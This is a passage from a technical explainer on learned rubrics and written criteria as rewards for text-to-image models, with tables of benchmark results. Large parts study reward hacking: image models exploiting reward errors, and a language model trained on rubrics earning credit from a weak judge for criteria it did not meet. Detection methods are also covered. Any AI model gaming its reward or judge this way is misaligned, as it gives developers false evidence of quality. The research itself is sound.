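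5. Gemini studies 16 pairs that the weighted criteria got wrong and proposes new criteria to cover them.

Steps 3 to 5 run for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the rubric that does best on separate validation pairs.

The regression uses the Bradley–Terry model, as scalar reward models do, but the hidden score has to be a weighted sum of the judge's answers:

$$r(x) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x)$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>(x)* is the judge's score for image *x* on criterion *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric weights lighting at 1.5 and correct text at 0.6. Poster A scores 0.9 for lighting and 0.2 for text, and poster B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their totals are 1.47 and 1.29, so the model gives A a 54 percent chance of being preferred, even though its text probably contains errors.

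Fitting minimizes

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-d_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the preferred image's total minus the other's in pair *i*. The first part penalizes wrong predictions, and the second charges a price of λ for every unit of weight. A criterion that improves the predictions only slightly isn't worth its price, so its weight falls to exactly zero. If two criteria nearly always get the same answers, the regression tends to keep just one.

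Kao and colleagues keep at most 20 criteria, all with positive weights. When they allowed negative weights, accuracy barely improved, and meeting a criterion could lower an image's reward. Requiring positive weights makes the rubric easier to read, but it assumes no criterion describes something people generally dislike.

The rubric depends on more data than the 256 pairs. The researchers used an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, and such models are usually trained on many thousands of votes.

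### Three other methods

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), also from May, describes a method without weights. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice. A separate call checks whether each rubric supports the choice, and the model revises any that fail, up to five times, before discarding them. A language model then merges the rubrics that pass into one, using as few as 100 pairs in all. The judge reads this rubric, looks at two images together and picks the better one without scoring each criterion separately. Isenberg's account of criticism suggests a similar use of criteria, to direct attention before an overall verdict.

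The verification is a weak test, because the verifier also sees the images. On HPDv3, the preference dataset behind HPSv3, the judges in the paper pick the preferred image in 67 to 77 percent of pairs without a rubric. A rubric could therefore pass because the verifier would have picked the preferred image without it. About 87 percent of rubrics passed at the first attempt, and the method discarded fewer than 4 percent.

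*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) began with a checklist written by people. Trained annotators answered about 60 yes-or-no questions about each of 48,000 images, giving three million answers, and a vision-language model learned to answer the same questions. The reward is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes". Learning these weights took much less data than teaching the model to answer the questions. *VisionReward* used 44,000 preference pairs, but far fewer would have been enough. According to the appendix of the first version (2024), accuracy on one test was 77.6 percent with 200 pairs and stopped improving at 81.3 percent with 4,000.

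Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained a model to write a critique before giving scores. A larger model first wrote critiques of 80,000 image pairs after being told which image people had preferred. It then had to identify the preferred image from each critique alone, and did so correctly for 72 percent of them. This test does little to catch invented details, because each critique lists a winner under every heading and the images aren't shown. Finally, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write similar critiques without being told which image people had preferred.

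### How well do the criteria predict choices?

Kao and colleagues tested their rubrics on MMRB2, a benchmark with 1,000 text-to-image pairs labelled by experts, and on HPSv3's own test set. These are the percentages of pairs in which each method picked the preferred image:

| Method | MMRB2 | HPSv3's test set |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, a scalar model | 59.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing the images directly | 59.4 | 60.4 |
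| Qwen3-VL-8B with learned criteria | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, comparing directly | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with learned criteria | 65.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, comparing directly | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash with learned criteria | 70.8 | 70.0 |

The criteria in this table came from HPSv3's training pairs. Criteria learned from PickScore's pairs brought Gemini to 71.4 percent on MMRB2, or six more correct pairs out of 1,000. Even the small judge's 3-point lead over HPSv3 could plausibly be due to chance in a sample of this size.

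HPSv3 clearly outperforms the learned criteria on its own test set. It was trained on far more votes from the same source, while MMRB2 has different images and voters. The small judge's lead on MMRB2 may therefore be due more to how badly HPSv3 transfers than to how well the criteria work.

Gemini's results suggest that the criteria partly reflect the particular voters they were learned from. On HPSv3's test set, criteria learned from HPSv3's voters raised Gemini's accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 1.2 points for criteria learned from PickScore's voters. The test has more than 34,000 pairs, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

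Direct comparison is also a demanding baseline, because the judge sees both images at once. With the learned criteria, it scores each image alone, which is more convenient for training. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored images alone without criteria, it matched only 26.5 percent of people's choices, mainly because it gave many pairs the same score and the test counted ties as wrong. Counting ties as half right raises this to 58.0 percent. By that measure, learned criteria added about 4 points for this judge and 9 for Gemini. Some of the gain may come from adding up 20 probabilities, which rarely produces a tie.

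But the choice of criteria matters too. An earlier method, AutoRule, also extracts criteria from explanations but gives them equal weight and doesn't test which ones predict choices. With Gemini as judge, it reached 64.7 or 67.6 percent on MMRB2, depending on the source of the pairs, compared with 71.4 and 70.8 for AutoRubric-T2I.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports gains of 1.7 to 6.3 points over direct comparison, with the largest in image editing. For text-to-image pairs in MMRB2, the rubric raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.6 to 62.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.1 to 78.9. Qwen3-VL-8B's final score was close to that of its counterpart in AutoRubric-T2I (62.5 percent), but it started lower, so its larger gain partly reflects a weaker baseline. On HPSv3's test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.6 percent without the rubric and 78.3 with it, compared with 76.9 for HPSv3 in the same paper.

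The checklist in *VisionReward* matched 81.7 percent of people's choices on HPDv2, an older preference dataset, compared with 83.3 and 83.5 percent for the two best scalar models. That is a small loss of accuracy for a reward whose parts a developer can read. The 8-billion-parameter model in *RationalRewards* scored 64.2 percent on MMRB2, up from 59.4 percent before training.

The designers in the TASTE study agreed on how to order only 55 to 61 percent of pairs. The experts' choices in MMRB2 must be more predictable than that, since Gemini 3.1 Pro matches nearly 79 percent of them.

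### Which learned criteria concern beauty?

Since votes also reflect prompt faithfulness and obvious faults, a rubric could predict them well without containing anything about beauty. The weights in *VisionReward* suggest that this is largely what happened:

| Question | Correlation with people's choices | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt asks for? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
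| Does the image avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Are the colours not ugly? | 0.232 | 0.042 |
| Are the colours beautiful? | 0.115 | 0.000 |
| Is the background beautiful? | −0.019 | 0.000 |
| Is the human face very beautiful? | −0.046 | 0.000 |
| Are the lighting and shadows very beautiful? | −0.055 | 0.000 |

Prompt faithfulness has about half of the total weight, and every question about whether something is beautiful has none. Questions about faults predict choices better than questions about merits, which fits Sibley and Kulka's view that faults are easier to establish by rule.

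A weight of zero doesn't prove that voters were indifferent to beauty. The regression set negative weights to zero, and it can give no weight to a question that overlaps with others. The model also answered "Are the colours beautiful?" correctly only 66 percent of the time, which makes its answers less useful for predicting votes. The images came from older datasets and probably had many obvious faults. If newer models rarely make those mistakes, people's choices between their images may depend more on beauty.

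In *RationalRewards*, critiques of text-to-image pairs cover faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and rendered text, with no separate heading for beauty. The heading for physical and visual quality mentions composition, but an image earns the top score there by being physically plausible and free of visible artifacts.

AutoRubric-T2I gives beauty a larger part. Kao and colleagues print four rubrics, one for each combination of two judges and two sources of pairs. Of the 76 criteria in total, about ten concern beauty, on a generous count. In the rubric for Qwen3-VL-8B and HPSv3's pairs, the criterion with the largest weight (1.52) requires "realistic and sophisticated lighting, color palettes, and atmospheric effects" as specified. Other rubrics include criteria for cinematic production values rather than the look of a stock photo, or for watercolours that stay luminous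 rather than muddy. Most of the remaining criteria concern sharpness, texture, anatomy, rendered text or requested details.

Some of the criteria make little sense as instructions. One, with a weight of 0.76, says that an image should put composition and atmosphere ahead of correct text or object counts when its aesthetic quality is much higher. That describes a choice between two images, but the judge sees only one and has to answer yes or no. Another criterion in the same rubric, with a weight of only 0.02, says that an image shouldn't leave out requested objects for visual appeal. The weights measure how well the judge's "yes" predicts votes, however the judge interpreted the criteria, so they don't establish that HPSv3's voters forgave missing objects in beautiful pictures, though they may have.

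Another rubric gives its largest weight, 1.84, to the texture of well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean". The judge is instructed to answer "yes" if a criterion mentions something the prompt didn't request, so this criterion should rarely separate two images. Its large weight may mean that the regression overfitted to a few pairs. Or the judge may answer "yes" more confidently for any image with convincing textures. In that case the criterion measures visual quality in general, and its wording is misleading.

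The two judges also ended up with different rubrics from the same source of votes, HPSv3's pairs. The 8-billion-parameter judge's rubric was led by lighting and coherence, while the 32-billion-parameter judge's was led by detailed textures and the requested emotional expression. Many sets of criteria can predict the same choices about equally well, so neither rubric is the only possible description of what the voters valued.

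*Auto-Rubric as Reward* prints a merged rubric with ten themes, two of which clearly concern beauty. The composition theme includes "aesthetic harmony and intentional design", and the colour theme includes whether transitions are visually pleasing. Both leave the judge to decide what is harmonious or pleasing. Several other themes reward realistic materials and natural imperfections, much as RubricRL's craft criteria do.

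### Training on learned criteria

Kao and colleagues used the learned rubrics to train SD3.5 Medium, with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge. On short prompts in TIIF, a benchmark for following instructions, rubrics learned from HPSv3's pairs raised the score from 65.3 to 71.6, while using HPSv3 itself as the reward raised it to 68.8. On short prompts in UniGenBench++, a similar benchmark, the rubrics raised the score from 61.0 to 62.7, while HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8.

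UniGenBench++ also measures whether an image has the style the prompt asked for, such as watercolour. Wang and colleagues also used it, comparing their critique-based reward with the scalar reward MultiReward. The table's last column refers to AutoRubric-T2I in the first four rows and to *RationalRewards* in the other three.

| Image model and prompts | Scalar reward | Style score before training | After scalar reward | After learned criteria or critiques |
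|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium, short | HPSv3 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| SD3.5 Medium, long | HPSv3 | 91.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| SD3.5 Medium, short | PickScore | 87.6 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| SD3.5 Medium, long | PickScore | 91.7 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | MultiReward | 85.0 | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium | MultiReward | 89.8 | 77.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen-Image | MultiReward | 94.7 | 83.8 | 96.6 |

The scalar rewards lowered the style score in every row. An image model trained on them may drift towards whatever look scores well, even when the prompt asked for something else. Training on criteria or critiques mostly kept the requested style or improved it slightly. Results on TIIF are less consistent. HPSv3 raised the TIIF style score on short prompts and lowered it on long ones, but the scores mostly differ by multiples of 3.3 points, which suggests that this part of the test has only about 30 items.

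These scores measure how well an image matches the requested style, not how good the image is. Kao and colleagues also asked 30 graduate students to pick the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. The images came from the original model and from three models trained with a scalar reward, AutoRule and AutoRubric-T2I, respectively. The students picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

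The students were meant to choose the image that best satisfied the prompt, while also considering visual quality, and the instructions encouraged them to look at objects, positions and attributes. The result is good evidence of better prompt following but weak evidence of better aesthetics. The paper's confidence interval of 40.7 to 48.9 percent is also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 600 answers were independent. The answers came from only 20 sets of four images, and the 30 answers about each set depend heavily on how those images turned out.

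### Does the rubric do the work, or the judge?

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that judge models already encode people's preferences but lack a stable, structured way to apply them. A rubric provides that structure by having the judge assess each quality separately. Alternatively, the judge's choices may depend mostly on its implicit preferences, with the rubric adding only a little.

The paper has some good evidence for its claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 75.9 percent of people's choices on HPDv3 without a rubric, 77.5 percent with a rubric written by the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2 percent with its own. Since even the weaker model's rubric helped, a judge doesn't have to write the criteria itself to benefit from them. Accuracy also rose with more candidate rubrics per pair, from 69.8 percent with one to 74.4 percent with 20 when Qwen3-VL-8B was the judge.

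The choice of judge matters more than the choice of rubric. When each judge used its own rubrics, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.2 percent on HPDv3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 percent, a gap of about 8 points. Giving Gemini rubrics from a different author changed its score by less than 2 points.

Training shows the same pattern. The researchers trained FLUX.1 Dev with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, once with the rubric and once without it:

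| Benchmark | Before training | Judge alone | Judge with rubric | Share of the gain from the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 79% |
| DPG-Bench | 83.84 | 85.02 | 85.76 | 61% |
| TIIF | 71.09 | 75.69 | 76.85 | 80% |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 60.97 | 64.76 | 65.89 | 77% |

GenEval checks for the requested objects and their number, but none of the ten themes in the printed rubric mentions either. If the researchers used that rubric in training, the judge must have taken these requirements from the prompt, which it also sees. Wang and colleagues likewise found that an unaided judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, produced 5.6 of the 9.4 points that FLUX.1 Dev gained on UniGenBench++.

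Wang and colleagues' small model improved when its training used information about people's preferences, but not when it learned from a larger model's judgments alone. The version trained without the preferences scored 57.4 percent on MMRB2, lower than before training. The version trained on critiques written with knowledge of the preferences scored 64.2 percent, compared with 64.1 percent for the larger model itself.

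*Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports a test of position bias that supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B the image pairs from HPDv3 in their original order and then with the images swapped. They also tested a version whose rubric writer saw example pairs with people's choices and reasons.

| Judge | Original order | Swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 84.5 | 49.9 | 67.2 |
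| With rubric | 86.0 | 54.4 | 70.2 |
| With rubric and human examples | 90.1 | 79.8 | 85.0 |

The rubric alone did little to reduce the bias, but adding examples removed most of it. The examples also seem to have taught the judge something about the voters. The large gap suggests that the preferred image usually comes first in the original order. If it always does, and the bias always favours the first image, then without a rubric the judge chose by position in 34.6 percent of pairs and was right in 76 percent of the others. With the examples, it chose by position in only 10.3 percent and was right in 89 percent of the others, even though these included many pairs it had previously decided by position. According to the paper, the examples help the judge weigh features consistently. But the right weights depend on what the voters like, which the judge apparently didn't know without the examples.

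The structured criteria help, but they account for only part of the accuracy, and their effect depends on how the judge model interprets their wording. A developer who switches judge models should refit the weights, even if the rubric hasn't changed.

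## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on an aesthetic reward?

An aesthetic reward can be accurate for nearly all ordinary images and still be inaccurate for most of the images a model trained on it produces, because training favours high-scoring images, including those scored highly by mistake.

### Why the highest-scoring images can be bad

Suppose an image model makes three kinds of poster, and a reward scores them all correctly except the garish ones:

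| Kind of poster | Share | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Garish | 1% | 2 | 9 |

If we pick two posters of different kinds at random, the reward puts them in the right order 90 percent of the time. That is far better than real scalar reward models do. But suppose a developer generates a batch of posters and keeps the one with the highest reward:

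| Posters generated | Average reward of the poster kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing from ten posters helps because the batch probably includes a good one and rarely includes a garish one. A batch of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one garish poster, and the developer keeps it whenever it appears. Reward training has a similar effect and can go further, producing images that the reference model would almost never make and that no voter has judged.

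Accuracy on ordinary pairs gives little warning of this. If the reward gave garish posters a 7 instead of a 9, its accuracy would rise only from 90 to 91 percent, but the developer who generated 1,000 posters would almost always keep a good one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every score is harmless, because the order stays the same. Errors do harm when they favour the outputs that optimization selects. As optimization continues, true quality can rise and then fall, keep improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the errors.

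### Four rewards and the same distorted objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | People's preferences | Vivid, oversaturated colours, and more mistakes in following the prompt |
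| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds the requested objects | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with lower aesthetic scores |
| ORM | Whether a judge model finds that the image matches the prompt | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier improvement, but still oversaturated |

With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. All four rewards also led to distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

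To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. They then checked which image each reward scored higher:

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
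| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Their own artifact reward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than guessing. The LAION predictor did worse than guessing, and a gap as large as 84 to 118 would be fairly unlikely by chance, so training on its scores may even encourage such flaws. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, presumably because a bent tennis racket is still recognizable as one, so they did little to discourage the distortions.

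The artifact reward is a written criterion. A judge model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the image contains artifacts, and the reward is the probability it gives to "no". Hong and colleagues started with a rough question and used an automatic procedure to improve it on about 200 labelled images. The final version includes irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, along with an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. With this question, the judge detected flaws better than any of the scorers they compared it with, although the question had the advantage of being tuned for that purpose.

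Adding the artifact reward to training made the images more realistic. On a benchmark where GPT-4o scores images from 0 to 1, training the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. With both rewards, realism rose to 0.66 and the aesthetic score was 0.58. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o partly shares HPS's bias towards strong colour, and the images produced with both rewards may not look worse to people. The effect of HPS on realism depends on the starting model. Training the smaller Janus-Pro on HPS alone raised its realism from 0.36 to 0.45.

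### An unrequested person behind the snowball

More recent scalar models have similar problems. Kao and colleagues trained SD3.5 Medium on HPSv3 for 500 steps, then prompted it for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The model added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. The model they trained on learned criteria drew only the hat and the snowball. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common it is, but *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports the same behaviour with a different reward model. That reward model tended to favour pictures of people, and the image model began adding unrequested people to scenes. The image model also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify realism.

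Some reward models have the opposite fault and penalize rich detail. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP gave inappropriately low scores to highly detailed, beautiful images. CLIP and BLIP match images with text, so details that the prompt doesn't mention may lower the score. Training on such a reward could teach a model to leave those details out. PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP, and ImageReward is built on BLIP, but HPSv3 uses a newer vision-language model and may not have this fault.

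For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues measured the overall effect of training SD3.5 Medium on several preference rewards. Gemini 3 Flash compared each trained model with the original. People instead compared each of these models, including the original, with one trained on PickScore and a faithfulness checklist together. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate from those votes how often people would prefer each trained model to the original:

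| Reward | Wins against the original, judged by Gemini | Estimate from people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52% | 50% |
| HPSv3 | 33% | 43% |
| ImageReward | 33% | 6% |
| Four preference rewards combined | 38% | 35% |

None of these rewards clearly improved the model. ImageReward did the most damage, and Gemini greatly underestimated the damage. Combining four rewards didn't solve the problem, probably because they share some biases.

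The training method matters too. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION predictor and used ImageReward only as a check. An existing method, DRaFT, raised the aesthetic score from 5.40 to 7.22, but the ImageReward score fell from 0.90 to 0.19, even though the researchers had chosen the last version before obvious over-optimization. Their own method, which searches for varied, high-scoring images and trains the model to imitate them, reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 and an ImageReward score of 0.95. Raising the aesthetic score therefore doesn't always reduce other qualities, at least as far as ImageReward can measure them.

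### Repairing a reward with written criteria

The main argument for written criteria is that a developer who notices a fault can add a criterion against it. For example, *WeLM-Image* describes a judge that checks for signs that an image is synthetic, such as plastic textures and implausibly uniform lighting.

Ban and colleagues tested this kind of repair in their work combining preference and rubric rewards. They first trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on a preference score, a faithfulness checklist and criteria against unrequested additions. They then examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring faults. The model sometimes added garbled text, and it made images look like photographs even when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. For each fault, they wrote a question for a judge to answer. To check for drift towards photographs, the judge compares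 the new image with one from the original model, because style drift is hard to detect from a single image.

They compared two ways of using these checks in training. Rewarding images for passing them gave poor results. A model can earn that reward by learning to satisfy the detector, for instance by avoiding text altogether. Their own design, which uses the checks as a veto, worked much better:

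$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Here *z* is the image's preference score relative to the average, and *v* is 1 if the judge detects a fault and 0 otherwise. Passing the judge's check adds nothing to an image's score. An image with garbled text gets 0 if its score is 1.5, but if its score is −0.5, it keeps that score.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model to the original. For each reward, the researchers used the best of five saved versions of the model:

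| Reward | Wins against the original |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness checklist alone | 36.6% |
| Preference score alone | 50.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% |
| The same, with criteria against additions on every prompt | 60.5% |
| The same, with those criteria only on strict prompts | 64.2% |
| The same, with fault checks as an extra reward | 52.6% |
| The same, with fault checks as a veto | 63.5% |

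The veto didn't raise the overall win rate (63.5 percent with it and 64.2 without). The repaired model won more often because of clean text and faithfulness, but it clearly lost to the original on 234 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 204 for the unrepaired model. Only 92 prompts were losses for both models, so the repair seems to have replaced some failures with others. Averaging the two models' parameters raised the win rate to 66.0 percent. In Arena's blind comparisons by people, the averaged model scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. This supports the combined approach but doesn't test the rubrics on their own.

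### Meeting the criteria to the letter

The same experiments show that a model can satisfy written criteria and still make a worse picture. One prompt asked for children's toys only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. The model trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. A judge checking for toys can recognize a wooden horse more easily than a shape in steam, so adding the horse helps the picture meet that criterion.

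A criterion against unrequested objects should prevent this, but a model can also satisfy it by leaving out harmless details. When Ban and colleagues applied such criteria to every prompt, the model removed such details and in one case reduced the background to flat white.

The clearest failure of a written rubric for images came from training on the faithfulness checklist alone. Even the best model trained this way lost nearly two-thirds of its comparisons with the original model. Its images had washed-out detail and sometimes lacked the requested style or scenery, even though the checklist includes questions about style. But the checklist had no aesthetic criteria, so this result mainly shows what happens to qualities that a rubric leaves out.

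Few experiments train an image model on rubric rewards until it fails, and the evidence is especially thin for aesthetic rubrics. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues replaced PickScore with about ten aesthetic questions per prompt and trained for 1,000 steps. The model did 1.7 percentage points worse than one trained with PickScore, and the reward took about ten times as much computation. They conclude that preference scores suit aesthetics better, but a difference that small could be due to chance with 1,000 test prompts. Kao and colleagues report that images from scalar rewards got visibly worse during training while those from learned criteria held up. But they stopped at 500 steps and penalized the model for drifting from the reference model, so the criteria might still fail under harder training.

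It is also unclear how easily an image model can get undeserved high scores from the judge. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, the judge's answers matched a human annotator's on 91.9 percent of 1,810 questions, but the images came from a model that hadn't been trained against that judge. Training against the judge may exploit its few wrong answers, as with the garish posters.

### What happened with text

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a language model to answer medical and science questions, using rubrics written for each question. They ran the training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions.

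At regular intervals, the researchers measured how often all three checkers rejected criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent for science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other kept improving.

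Over a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. A poster criterion such as "the lettering is legible and suits the music" has the same weakness, because a judge may give the point for legibility alone. Splitting it into two criteria would help.

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the three checkers used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

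Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Their evidence is a correlation, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help. Still, the wooden horse looks like a visual version of the same problem. In the FLUX.2-dev experiments, questions about requested content outnumbered those about unwanted content by seven to one, although the two groups had equal weight on strict prompts. Some image rubrics deliberately cover more faults. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a rubric for images of people trying on clothes that has a compulsory section on problems such as ghosting, blur and duplicated limbs.

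Researchers have proposed several ways to detect or reduce gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases to see when a model began to exploit them. For images, a developer could give a judge a secret bias towards sunsets and watch for sunsets in the output. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, and measures gaming by the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. Dropping criteria may make each one harder to exploit, but it can't protect a quality that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

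A developer could test an aesthetic rubric by training an image model on it past the point where the reward looks satisfactory, saving versions throughout the run. People who haven't seen the criteria would then compare each version's images with the original model's. If their preference for the new images fell while the rubric score kept rising, the developer would know roughly when the rubric had stopped working, and could examine the later images to see what the criteria had left out.

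## Does training on such criteria make images look alike?

A model that has learned to make one excellent jazz poster could make nearly the same poster for every jazz concert. Its reward would stay high, because a judge model usually scores each image on its own, and a criterion such as "the composition has energy" doesn't compare the image with others. Developers have to measure variety separately, across a set of images.

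### Sameness within and between prompts

Homogenization can happen at several levels. The images for one prompt may be nearly identical. Images for different prompts may share a motif or a look, so that a wedding and a car race both get the same golden light. Different models, or different users of one model, may produce similar images. Homogenization can occur at one level without occurring at another. For example, a reward fitted to each user could give every user a narrow range of images, while the ranges differ widely from user to user.

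To measure variety for one prompt, researchers usually generate several images from different random starting noise, compute a distance between each pair and take the average. They have several distances to choose from:

- LPIPS compares a neural network's responses at matching positions in the two images, so it is sensitive to layout and texture.
- DINO distance uses a network that summarizes each image as a list of numbers. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, and depends more on what the image contains.
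- DreamSim is a distance that its developers designed to match people's judgements of visual similarity.

Moving the trumpeter from the left of the poster to the right will probably change LPIPS more than DINO distance. Researchers can also use both distances to compare images made for different prompts or by different models.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set contains. Researchers put the similarities between all *n* images in a table, divide every entry by *n*, and find the table's eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, which add up to 1. The score is

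$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Four identical images score 1, and four images with nothing in common score 4. Two different posters, each appearing twice, score 2. But four posters with a similarity of 0.75 between every pair also score about 2, so you can't tell from the score whether a set contains duplicates or variations on a theme.

All these measures count any difference between images as variety, including errors such as a hand with seven fingers. If training removes botched images, measured variety can therefore fall without the loss of anything users would miss.

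### How a small lead in score becomes a large one

The usual training objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the trained model produces image *y*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) the reference model's probability. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy. The objective is

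$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for ln π(*y*) gives ln π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every image. The best policy is therefore

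$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Because the reward is in the exponent, if one image scores β higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by *e*, or about 2.7. If it scores 5β higher, the ratio is multiplied by about 148.

Suppose the reference model makes jazz posters in four styles, equally often, and β is 0.02. The table compares a graded aesthetic score with a checklist of ten yes-or-no criteria, one of which the woodcuts fail:

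| Style | Graded score | Share of outputs after training | Checklist score | Share of outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodcut | 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Collage | 0.82 | 1.7% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| Watercolour | 0.84 | 4.6% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| Photograph | 0.90 | 93.0% | 1.0 | 33.3% |

After training on the graded score, nearly all the images are photographs, even though the styles' scores are fairly close. After training on the checklist, the three styles that pass keep equal shares. If two people gave the model this prompt, they would get the same style 25 percent of the time before training, 87 percent after training on the graded score and 33 percent after training on the checklist.

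With a larger β of 0.1, the graded score would give photographs only 42 percent of the outputs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that if one image scores higher than all the others, the best policy puts all its probability on that image as β approaches zero. A checklist usually has no single top scorer, because many images can meet every criterion. As β approaches zero, the policy then produces only those images, in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

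A pass-or-fail criterion can therefore leave style unconstrained, unlike a graded score. For the same reason, it can't turn a competent poster into an excellent one. When developers use a checklist for prompt faithfulness and a scalar model for appearance, as Tencent does, the scalar model is still likely to make the images more alike in style.

### Why the ties rarely hold

For several reasons, a real checklist may not leave style as free as the example suggests.

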